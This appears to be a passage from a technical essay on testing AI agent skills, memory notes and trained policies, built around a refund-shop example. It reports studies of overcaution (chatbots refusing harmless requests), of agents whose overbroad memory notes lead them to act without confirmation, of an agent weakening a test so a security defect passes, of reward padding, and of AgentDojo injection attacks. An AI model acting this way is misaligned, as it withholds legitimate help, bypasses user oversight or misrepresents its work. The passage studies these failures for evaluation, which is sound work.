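Compared with the seed, the refund skill lowers the rate of missed applications by 35 percentage points and raises the rate of wrongful ones by 95. The repair removes the increase in wrongful applications but loses two of the seven extra correct refunds, perhaps because the agent now looks for a balance on orders that have none. The loss could also be noise, since it is only two orders out of 20.

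The unrepaired skill could still have a higher average success rate over live traffic. If 60% of requests concern ordinary orders under $50, a ten-point rise in missed applications on those orders lowers the overall success rate by 6 points. Gift cards make up 5% of requests, so fixing nearly all of them raises it by only 4.75 points. But a missed application delays a refund, while a wrongful one can cost the shop the full value of the card. The shop should therefore set separate limits for the rates of missed and wrongful applications.

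Even if the repaired skill had passed all 20 gift-card cases, its true wrongful-application rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The 20 cases also test only one boundary. A shop that can write only 20 pairs will find more faults by writing two or three for each of several boundaries, such as prepaid phone credit, half-used ink cartridges and orders it has already refunded once.

### Refusing harmless requests

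*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures both kinds of error for the rule that a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests. It contains 250 safe questions that share words with dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe counterparts made by minimal edits, such as how to kill a person. A chatbot that refuses a safe question applies the rule where it should not, and one that answers an unsafe question fails to apply it where it should.

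They tested two of the models with and without a system prompt that stressed safety. The table counts full refusals only.

| Model | Safety prompt | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | no | 14% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 | yes | 38% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B | no | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | yes | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | standard prompt | 6.4% | 97.5% |

The prompt was a reasonable trade-off for Mistral, because it raised refusals of unsafe questions by 64 points and refusals of safe ones by about nine. For Llama 2, a similar prompt raised wrongful refusals by 24 points and added almost no protection, because the model already refused nearly all unsafe questions. On a test of unsafe questions alone, that prompt would have looked like a slight improvement.

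Röttger and colleagues attribute the wrongful refusals to *lexical overfitting*, in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" rather than to the meaning of the sentence. They suspect that such words appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, but they could not check because the training data were not public.

Newer models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in XSTest, but they still refuse many other harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which refused 0.4 to 2.8% of XSTest prompts and 15.2 to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three frontier models refused more than half of a set of legitimate biology research requests. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of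 the legitimate requests and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusal rate did not simply rise with the level of risk.

The newer prompts are harder, which explains part of the contrast with XSTest, and a company may accept many wrongful refusals in biology to prevent a disaster. Still, a low error rate on one set of lookalikes does not carry over to others. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had time to correct the particular confusions it tests for.

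### Notes that go beyond the original request

Liang and colleagues tested the notes that agents write for themselves. They distinguish two ways an agent can act outside W. If the note's wording covers the new situation, the agent overgeneralised when it wrote the note; otherwise, it overgeneralised when it acted. A raw transcript of the original session records what the user said without adding a broader rule, so any harm it causes must arise when the agent acts.

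In the main experiment, the agent began with one of 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six phrases like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note. Pairing every chore with every phrase gave 120 sessions per model.

The agent then started a fresh session with either the note, the transcript or no memory, and received a high-stakes simulated task. In 200 of these tasks, inspecting the situation would reveal a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would reveal the problem. A model judge rated the stakes of the tasks out of 10, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the new tasks. An action counted as unsafe if the agent took it without asking or checking.

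Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in less than 1% of episodes. With their own notes in memory, the rates were 66 to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35 to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the set of tasks. In one note, Sonnet 4.6 had written that the user did not want to be asked before the agent acted. With that note in memory, the agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten trials, whereas it raised the problem every time without the note.

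The size of the effect varied a good deal between models. These are the percentages of unsafe actions on the 100 everyday tasks where the agent should have asked the user:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 16.1 |
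| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

For most of these models, notes did more harm than transcripts, so much of the problem seems to come from how the notes are written. But a third of Sonnet 4.6's episodes went wrong even with an accurate transcript, and notes and transcripts were equally harmful for Opus 4.8, so better note-taking alone would not have protected those users.

Even when the user did not waive confirmation and only said "you should prioritize speed here" during a chore, the resulting notes raised the rates to 51–72% for Sonnet 4.6 and 13–28% for Opus 4.7. Requests for strict feedback were overgeneralised in the same way. With notes from such requests, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

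Another experiment comes closest to the one-fact change described above. In both halves, a test disagrees with code that the agent cannot edit. During the ten sessions when the agent builds up its notes, the code is right and the test is out of date, so the agent should update the test. In the 50 new cases, the test is right and the code has a defect, such as giving an unknown user an administrator's rights, so the agent should leave the test failing and report the problem. With its notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect in 82.3% of episodes, compared with 3.2% without memory and 0.8% with transcripts. Fable 5 did so in 5.3% of episodes with notes and never without them.

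These rates do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Liang and colleagues scripted the sessions and chose every new task to lie outside the scope of the note. The high-stakes tasks also differ from the chores in several ways, so the results don't show which difference mattered most. Without tests on further low-stakes chores, nobody can calculate how often a more cautious agent would fail to apply the note where it would be useful. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each memory with its scope and having the agent ask the user before it takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference, but they did not test either suggestion.

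### What an audit of the text can find

Reading a note takes less work than running an agent on hundreds of tasks. Liang and colleagues had a model rate the scope of 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93.0% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

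The ratings did not consistently predict behaviour. Notes rated at level 2 or below, the lower half of the scale, led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of episodes, compared with 86.0% for notes at the top level. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes still caused harm in most settings.

The wording may still matter. The median rating of the users' instructions was 1, so a note at level 2 may already have been too broad. Because 93% of the notes were broader than the instruction, there were few faithful ones to compare. In another test, Liang and colleagues gave the agent longer profiles of the user before it wrote its note. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote fewer standing rules, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%, but the notes that contained standing rules were as harmful as before. A developer can therefore use an audit to reject an obviously broad note, but should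 not use one to approve a note that looks narrow.

An audit can also suggest which boundary cases to write. Suppose all the requests behind the refund rule concerned unused goods sent by post and priced under $50, but the rule includes only the price. A developer who lists the omitted facts and changes each in turn will try a used item and an item sent by email, and either could lead the developer to think of gift cards.

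### Skills that state their own limits

If a missing condition causes the harm, an obvious repair is to add it to the skill. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Not to Imitate* on agents that look up skills from past tasks. An ordinary skill in their library has a goal, a procedure and a list of tools. To these they add conditions for using the skill, warning signs, actions to avoid and advice on recovering from errors, drawn partly from failed attempts. Their system also checks each proposed action against these fields and can give the agent a hint after a failure.

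They first looked at cases where the agent finds a similar skill that does not apply. Just before the agent names a tool, the model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. Lin and colleagues calculated

wrong-tool margin = highest logit of a similar but wrong tool − highest logit of the right tool or of calling none

Without any skills, the model preferred the wrong tool by a margin of 7.31. Adding two relevant-looking skills derived from successes raised the margin to 10.71. With the extra fields, it fell to 2.26. Blocking the model from using those fields when it chose a tool raised the margin again by 3.45.

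At a margin of 2.26, the wrong tool's token is still almost ten times as probable as the best correct one (e^2.26 = 9.6). The content of the new fields also explains only part of the improvement. When Lin and colleagues filled the same space with more text about the procedure, the margin fell from 10.71 to 5.14, about two thirds of the drop they got with the new fields.

The table shows the results on complete tasks for the small model Qwen3-8B, in percent. AgentDojo measures how much useful work an agent does when it encounters hidden instructions meant to take control of it.

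| | No skills | Ordinary skills | Skills with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, tool calls over several turns | 34.1 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| AppWorld, tasks across several apps | 29.8 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| AgentDojo, useful tasks completed | 41.0 | 31.5 | 35.9 |
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 8.0 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

Skills with stated limits did better than ordinary skills in every row, but the agent's completion rate for useful tasks on AgentDojo was still five points lower than with no skills. On BFCL, skills with stated limits and padded skills performed about equally in a direct comparison, so the gain there may come more from the longer text than from the limits.

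Results for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, show the trade-off between the two error rates. Adding limits to the skills raised its score from 49.0 to 51.0% on the BFCL tasks designed to tempt the agent into calling an unsuitable tool, but lowered it from 60.5 to 57.5% on the ordinary tasks. Each group has about 200 tasks, so the changes amount to about four tasks gained and six lost, and either could be noise. The same model gained much more on AppWorld, where adding limits raised its success rate from 66.1 to 76.2%. Adding only the conditions for use, without the warnings or recovery advice, lowered the rate from 66.1 to 60.1%.

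### How often skills misfire in practice

Most agents work on tasks that were not chosen to mislead them. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 528 matched sets of three runs on command-line and office tasks: one without help, one with notes on earlier workflows and one with a skill. A model judge labelled the main reason for each success or failure. It found that the agent misapplied or ignored its guidance in 10.0% of the runs with a skill and 0.8% of the runs without help.

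A wider category, which also includes running out of time, covered 78 of the 528 runs with skills and 19 of the runs without them. An agent without a skill has little guidance to misapply, so some of this difference follows from the definition. But skills also reduced the number of runs with errors in setup, output format, program logic or checking from 197 to 124, and the overall success rate was 61.9% with skills and 59.1% without.

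The label "misapplied or ignored" combines using a skill where it should not be used (A ∖ W) with failing to use it where it should be used (W ∖ A). These errors need opposite remedies, a narrower rule for the first and a more prominent rule for the second. Testing the agent on boundary cases and their originals would distinguish the two errors.

The same study suggests that irrelevant skills do little harm in most tasks. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged the library from five skills to 100, the proportion of skills used by the agent that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but its success rate hardly changed, at 36.4% and 39.3%. Lin and colleagues measured the effect in cases where following the retrieved skill was wrong, and such cases may be a small part of ordinary work.

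Agents can ignore rules as often as they misapply them. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) found that agents often retrieved a rule from memory without applying it, and that changing how the rule was presented closed most of the gap between retrieval and application. The paper warns that a memory which applies rules unprompted will also apply stale or mistaken ones, so a developer who makes a rule more prominent should measure the wrongful-application rate again.

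### Rules that lose their conditions in rewriting

Many agents revise their notes after every few tasks, and each revision can drop a condition from a rule that started with the right ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested GPT-5.4 on 19 grid puzzles that it had solved without notes. The model then wrote notes on those puzzles with access to the correct solutions. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the notes in one pass, but when it revised them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53% after ten rounds.

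The model had already solved the 19 puzzles, so some of the decline could be a return to its normal level. That is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because in a second experiment on 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten repetitions fell from 58.5% without notes to 55.1% after one round of notes and 38.5% after ten rounds.

A lesson can do harm if it loses the condition that limits its use. In the ALFWorld household simulation, lessons from tasks where the agent picks up an object and puts it somewhere began to interfere with tasks where it must clean the object in between. The more often the agent rewrote its lessons on the simpler task, the worse it did on the cleaning task. Its notes also became too narrow when it saw only one family of puzzles; it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

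The study compared several repairs on a stream of grid puzzles:

| How the agent updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Adds notes with the old ones in view, and never edits | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, but never edits | 64.0% |
| Adds notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no notes | 76.6% |

None of the repairs lowered average accuracy, so any useful applications they lost were fewer than the ones they saved. The drawbacks are that raw records keep growing and the agent has to read more text for every task. Keeping the records would not remove overgeneralisation either, since Liang and colleagues found that transcripts alone could lead to unsafe actions. The accuracy figures also combine wrongful and missed applications, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from preserving conditions.

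Sometimes a smaller repair is enough. In one set of notes for a simulated online shop, a single rule kept the agent clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. Deleting that rule raised the success rate.

### Boundaries that nobody has thought of

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A program that fails one draws the line in the wrong place, but a program that passes may also do so, because nobody can write every case near the line. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for XSTest, and the refusal rates on FalseReject show how much a nearly perfect score can miss.

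The refund shop can use sources besides imagination to add to its list of boundaries. Each exception in its written policy gives at least one pair. Old complaints and reversed payments show cases that staff once got wrong. The shop can also run several candidate skills on live requests, as described earlier, and read the requests on which they disagree, which can reveal a category that nobody had listed. All of these methods depend on what the shop has already written down or sold. If it starts selling concert tickets in the spring, no pair from the winter will reveal that the skill refunds tickets after the concert.

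For new products, the shop can add a default rule that the agent may refund at once only in categories someone has tested and must hand everything else to a colleague. This would stop the unchecked ticket refunds even if nobody had foreseen them. It would also delay every refund on a harmless new product until someone had written and run its first few pairs.

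## Policies trained into a model's weights

Instead of using a written skill, the refund shop could train the agent's model directly. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a program adjusts the model's weights until the model imitates a set of example solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts cases in an *environment*, usually a simulation that responds to its actions, and the program adjusts the weights to make the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods produce a policy, which may be to refund every order under $50 immediately. But the policy isn't written down, so the shop can't read it or add an exception for gift cards by editing the text.

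Training often covers thousands of cases, whereas a prompt optimiser may use a few dozen, so a trained policy is less likely than an optimised prompt to depend on accidental details of a few failures. But a trained policy has no written condition limiting its use, so when the agent applies it depends on what the training cases had in common. If every training order was for posted goods, nothing in the training determines what the agent will do with goods sent by email.

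### New levels and a moved coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. A program can generate as many levels as researchers need. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets did far worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and they needed thousands of training levels before the two scores were close. The group later found that the problem was common in Procgen, its collection of 16 generated games.

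The original CoinRun program always puts the coin at the far end of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training.

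Testing an agent on new levels from the same program shows whether it memorised the training levels, but not whether it learned the wrong goal. An agent that memorised layouts will fail on new levels, because the layout changes from level to level. But the coin is always at the end, so the goal is underspecified in the sense described earlier, just as requests about posted goods leave the handling of gift cards open. Suppose one agent heads for the coin and another heads for the end, both avoid obstacles equally well, and the second misses any coin that is elsewhere. If ε is the share of levels in which the coin is somewhere other than the end, their success rates differ by about ε. In the original program ε = 0, so the two agents have the same expected score on training, validation and test levels, however many levels there are.

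Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three things a developer can add to training. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt. A *task* is a goal with its constraints, starting conditions and test of success. An *environment* is the rules behind the tasks, which determine the possible actions, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. The researchers argue that agents need to train in many environments to cope with changed rules, and that more trajectories or tasks under fixed rules cannot replace this.

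By these definitions, moving the coin in a CoinRun level only creates a new task, because the rules of the game stay the same. A gift-card request is also a new task, since the agent has the same tools and order database. Developers can therefore expose either fault without building a new environment, but they do have to add a kind of task that the generator never produces.

### What carries over to a new environment

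Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments at a time, then tested them in all five. Within an environment, the training carried over well. After training only on easy shopping tasks, the 7B model (which has about 7 billion weights) improved its score on hard shopping tasks from 17.4 to 77.5. In other environments it gained much less:

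| 7B model trained on | Gain there, in points | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions answered by searching) | 14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The averages are 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. Training on BabyAI lowered the 7B model's score on WebShop from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of available actions that only BabyAI provides at every step. They argue that the agent came to rely on the list and then failed to choose valid actions without it.

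That explanation is plausible but incomplete. None of the other environments provides a list either, yet the same model improved slightly on ALFWorld and by almost six points on TextCraft. After the same BabyAI training, the smaller 3B model improved on WebShop from 15.3 to 28.4. Testing the 7B model in BabyAI could not have revealed the loss, because its score there rose to 88.8.

Training on a second environment can also undo transfer from the first. The 7B model scored 38.3 on WebShop after training on TextCraft, but only 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. A developer who validated the final model only on TextCraft and BabyAI would have missed the drop.

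Transfer was worse in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* by Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026). They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights separately on each of four environments and tested each resulting model on the other three. All 12 scores on the other environments fell, by about four points on average, while the scores on the training environments rose by 20 to 61 points. Unlike in the Qwen experiments, the starting model had already been fine-tuned on examples from three of the four environments, so it had specific abilities to lose.

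Another experiment changed what the training cases had in common by adding irrelevant text to what the agent read in about half of the attempts. In the household simulation ALFWorld, for example, the added text could describe a monitor showing a random shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. After training on WebShop with the extra text, the model's average score in the other three environments was 4.4 points higher than after training without it. When the model trained on ALFWorld or the puzzle game Sokoban instead, the improvement was just over one point. One explanation is that the agent had to learn to pick out the relevant text because it could no longer assume that all of it was relevant. The extra text was only a partial remedy, since eight of the nine scores were still below those of the model before reinforcement learning.

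### More environments or more cases from one

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that generates endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 others. All four models did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. An endless supply of one kind of problem therefore did not make up for a lack of variety.

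The 50 test environments were a random sample of the same collection, so this result is evidence about similar puzzles. Other benchmarks are a stricter test. Training on all 400 environments raised a strong 1.5B model's average score on six mathematics, code and logic benchmarks by 3.4 points, while continuing its original training added 0.5 points with more than three times the compute. The benchmarks consisted of reasoning problems rather than agent tasks with many steps.

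In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 coding problems spread over four kinds of environment did better on two mathematics benchmarks than one trained on 20,000 problems of a single kind. The paper tested only one of the four kinds on its own, so another kind might have transferred better.

*EnvFactory* (2026) trains agents to use tools. Their scores on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark rose as the number of training environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85. The paper describes the returns as diminishing because the first increase helped more. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second added only ten, so the gain per environment may not have fallen.

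Counting environments can mislead in the same way as counting cases from one template. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how different two environments are to an agent. For environments E and E′, the distance is

d(E, E′) = the largest value of D(P(record | π, E), P(record | π, E′)) over a set of probing agents π

where a record contains the agent's observations, actions and feedback over a fixed number of steps, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. A distance of zero means that these agents cannot tell the environments apart, even if the underlying code is different. But changing the product names in a shop simulator would also produce a positive distance, so the measure can identify duplicates without establishing that the other environments add useful variety.

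Variety can also have a cost when the amount of training is fixed. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model with half a billion weights on simulated worlds with exact rules for when an action is possible and what it changes. They then gave it new situations governed by the same rules. Two kinds of breadth had opposite effects:

| Change in the training data | Accuracy at identifying possible actions |
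|---|---|
| From 50 to 1,600 source examples, same rules | 39.0% to 61.8% |
| From 5 to 20 types of action | 88.1% to 65.1% |

More examples of the same rules helped, even though the model saw each example less often. More types of action made the rules harder to learn, including the rules already in the narrower set. On the same 200 questions about five shared action types, the model's accuracy at predicting the next state fell from 98.7% to 47.7% as the number of types in training rose from 5 to 20. If the examples were spread evenly, the model had only a quarter as much practice on each type with 20 types as with 5.

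This is compatible with the gains that Zeng and colleagues found from training on more environments. They tested models in unfamiliar environments, while Long and colleagues tested them on rules that were in the training data. More varied training may prepare a model for new rules but make it less reliable on each old one, especially when the model is small.

The length of the training cases also matters. One model was trained only on sequences of 16 actions, and another on sequences of 1, 4, 8 and 16. They predicted the final state about equally well for 16 actions, but the first model was 59 points behind on single actions. Similarly, a shop that trained a model only on its longest disputes could get a policy that mishandles simple refunds.

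### A search method outside its home rules

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, studied a task with answers that a program can check exactly. GlassGate, a program with nine hidden rules, allows or blocks requests from an AI agent. Each request is described by ten facts, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. A model sees one request and GlassGate's decision, and must name the facts that explain the decision. A set of facts is *sufficient* if every request that shares them gets the same decision. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any fact would make it insufficient.

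The model may ask a tool whether any set is sufficient. A simple method then always finds a minimal set:

1. Start with all ten facts.
2. Leave one out and ask whether the rest are still sufficient.
3. If they are, drop that fact for good. If they are not, put it back.
4. Repeat until every fact has had its turn.

They fine-tuned a 4B model on up to 2,000 worked examples of this method and, for comparison, trained copies of it on 148 correct solutions by larger models. They tested the trained models on 64 new GlassGate requests and on 48 requests governed by three public rule sets that were not used in training.

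| Training | GlassGate: sufficient | GlassGate: minimal | Public rules: sufficient | Public rules: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% | 85% | 8% |
| 148 solutions by larger models | 78% | 53% | 77% | 50% |
| 148 examples of the method | 100% | 69% | 98% | 40% |
| 2,000 examples of the method | 98% | 92% | 94% | 48% |

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the model's habit of checking for sufficiency transferred to the new rules (98% to 94%), but its search for a minimal set did not (92% to 48%). The evidence that the sufficiency check transferred is weak. A list of all the facts is always sufficient, and the untrained model already gave a sufficient answer on 85% of the public requests by naming about three facts too many, only nine points below the trained model's 94%.

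The failure to find minimal sets is much clearer. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a minimal answer on all 47 of the public requests that both it and the trained models received, so the requests weren't unusually hard. The trained model's tool calls suggest that it failed because it had learned to make ten checks, one for each GlassGate fact. It still made about ten on a set of rules with only three facts. Some of the method transferred, since the untrained model found minimal sets only 8% of the time.

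Training in the other direction gave a similar result. A model that learned from 80 worked examples on five public sets of rules found minimal answers for 92% of requests under those rules, but for 28% on GlassGate. In both experiments, testing only on new requests under the rules used in training would have suggested success.

They also continued training one model with reinforcement learning, using a reward computed without error. An early version of the reward gave too much credit for sufficient answers, so the model padded its lists. The reward rose slightly, while the share of minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%. With a corrected reward, the share of minimal answers rose from 63% to 83% on the 24 requests they used to monitor training, but only from 53% to 56% on the 64 test requests. They interpret this as a gain that did not transfer. However, all 88 requests came from GlassGate,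 and the rise on the monitoring set amounts to five requests, so chance may explain much of the difference.

### A development gain on 15 problems

Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *From Execution to Capability*, moved written procedures into a model's weights. A model compared successful and failed attempts at scientific programming problems and wrote general advice. A 27B model solved further problems with this advice in its context, and a 9B model learned from the solutions without seeing the advice. A control model learned from solutions that the 27B model had written without the advice.

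The 15 development problems helped to choose the procedures, the mix of training data and the version of the model. The 30 frozen problems played no part in these choices. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Solved | Before training | Control | Trained with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development steps, of 46 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Development problems, of 15 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Frozen steps, of 140 | 41 | 37 | 39 |
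| Frozen problems, of 30 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Compared with the control, the procedures added 10.9 points for steps (five steps) and 13.3 for whole problems (two problems) on the development set. On the frozen set, they added 1.5 points (two steps) and 3.3 points (one problem). The trained model also solved two fewer steps on the frozen set than it had before any training. Selection inflation probably explains part of the difference in gains between the two sets, but these counts are too small to establish whether the procedures transferred.

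Dong, Zhao and Xu also gave the procedures to both models as text. The 27B model then solved four of the frozen problems instead of one, and the 9B model solved two instead of one. A developer who has a written version of a procedure can read it and test it this way before training anything, but reading it will not show what the trained model learned from it.

### The same procedure in another notation

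A policy can also depend on the form the task took in training. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) presents the same scheduling problems as plain English, as graphs and as Python code. The task in each problem is to find the shortest time in which someone can finish a job when some of its steps can run in parallel. All three forms can be solved by the same method, finding the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

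Models trained on graphs or code did well on new problems in that form but did not reliably improve on the English ones. A 1.5B model that trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on English solved 78.2% of the 225 English test problems, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on English alone. In the reverse order, it solved only 43.1%, so training needed to end with the form used in the test.

The better model was still sensitive to wording. When Lin and colleagues presented the problems in African American Vernacular English, its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 57.3%. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, had the same score on the original wording but fell only to 72.4%. A random split of the original problems could not have distinguished the two models.

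### When to measure transfer

The amount of training also affects how well a model does on subjects it wasn't trained on. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. Scores on other subjects often fell at first, then rose above their starting level. The 14B model started at 44.1% on a test of graduate-level science. With 640 weight updates in each case, its score rose to 46.8% after one pass through 20,000 examples and to 59.9% after eight passes through 2,500 examples. A developer who tested transfer after a single pass might conclude that the training barely helped outside mathematics.

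Too much training also lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics, when the model was trained for 16 passes over the data at a high, constant learning rate. A developer therefore needs to measure transfer at several points during training, although each saved version then counts as another candidate when estimating selection inflation.

Training may have transferred habits of reasoning more than facts about mathematics. Training on solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised the 14B model's score on the science test to 53.0% and its score on a programming test from 37.5% to 43.8%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to check its work and abandon failed approaches. Weaker models mostly learned to write longer responses.

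The same training made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They would justify answering in their reasoning, for example by calling a request educational. The effect was much larger when the training solutions included the long reasoning. Persistently looking for a way to solve a problem is useful in mathematics, but the models apparently also did this with requests they should have refused. Tests of mathematics, code and science would not have revealed this.

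### Which measurements still work

Most tests of behaviour work for policies as they do for text. Methods that depend on reading or editing the procedure do not:

| Measurement | Use with a trained policy |
|---|---|
| Wins, regressions and confidence intervals | Unchanged, with the model before training as the seed |
| Boundary cases | Unchanged |
| Disagreement between candidates | Works with policies from separate training runs |
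| Swapping notes between cases | Replaced by training in one environment and testing in another |
| Auditing the text | Not possible, though tool calls reveal some habits |
| Deleting one rule and testing again | Usually requires new training |
| A guarantee based on the probability of the text | Does not apply |

Results also vary between training runs. Arunkumar and colleagues trained models on 148 examples of their search method, using three random seeds (the starting numbers for the program's random choices). The models found minimal answers for 69%, 88% and 97% of the same 64 GlassGate requests. When they repeated the reinforcement learning from a second copy of the starting model, the share of minimal answers fell to 6%. A claim about the training method therefore needs several training runs, because testing one policy more thoroughly only gives a better measurement of that policy.

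A policy trained into a model's weights also needs tests on unrelated work. An agent can load a refund skill only for refund requests, but changed weights also affect conversations about delivery times. A shop that trains a refund policy should therefore rerun its delivery, exchange and complaint cases, even though the training data included none of them.

Repairing a policy takes more work for the same reason. The shop can add a sentence about gift cards to a skill and compare the old and new versions the same afternoon. To repair a policy, it would have to add gift-card requests to the simulator, reward the agent for checking the balance, train again and repeat every test, because retraining may change the agent's behaviour on any request. A simpler safeguard is to change the refund tool so that it rejects any gift-card refund without a balance check. The policy would still attempt these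 refunds, but the tool would block them.
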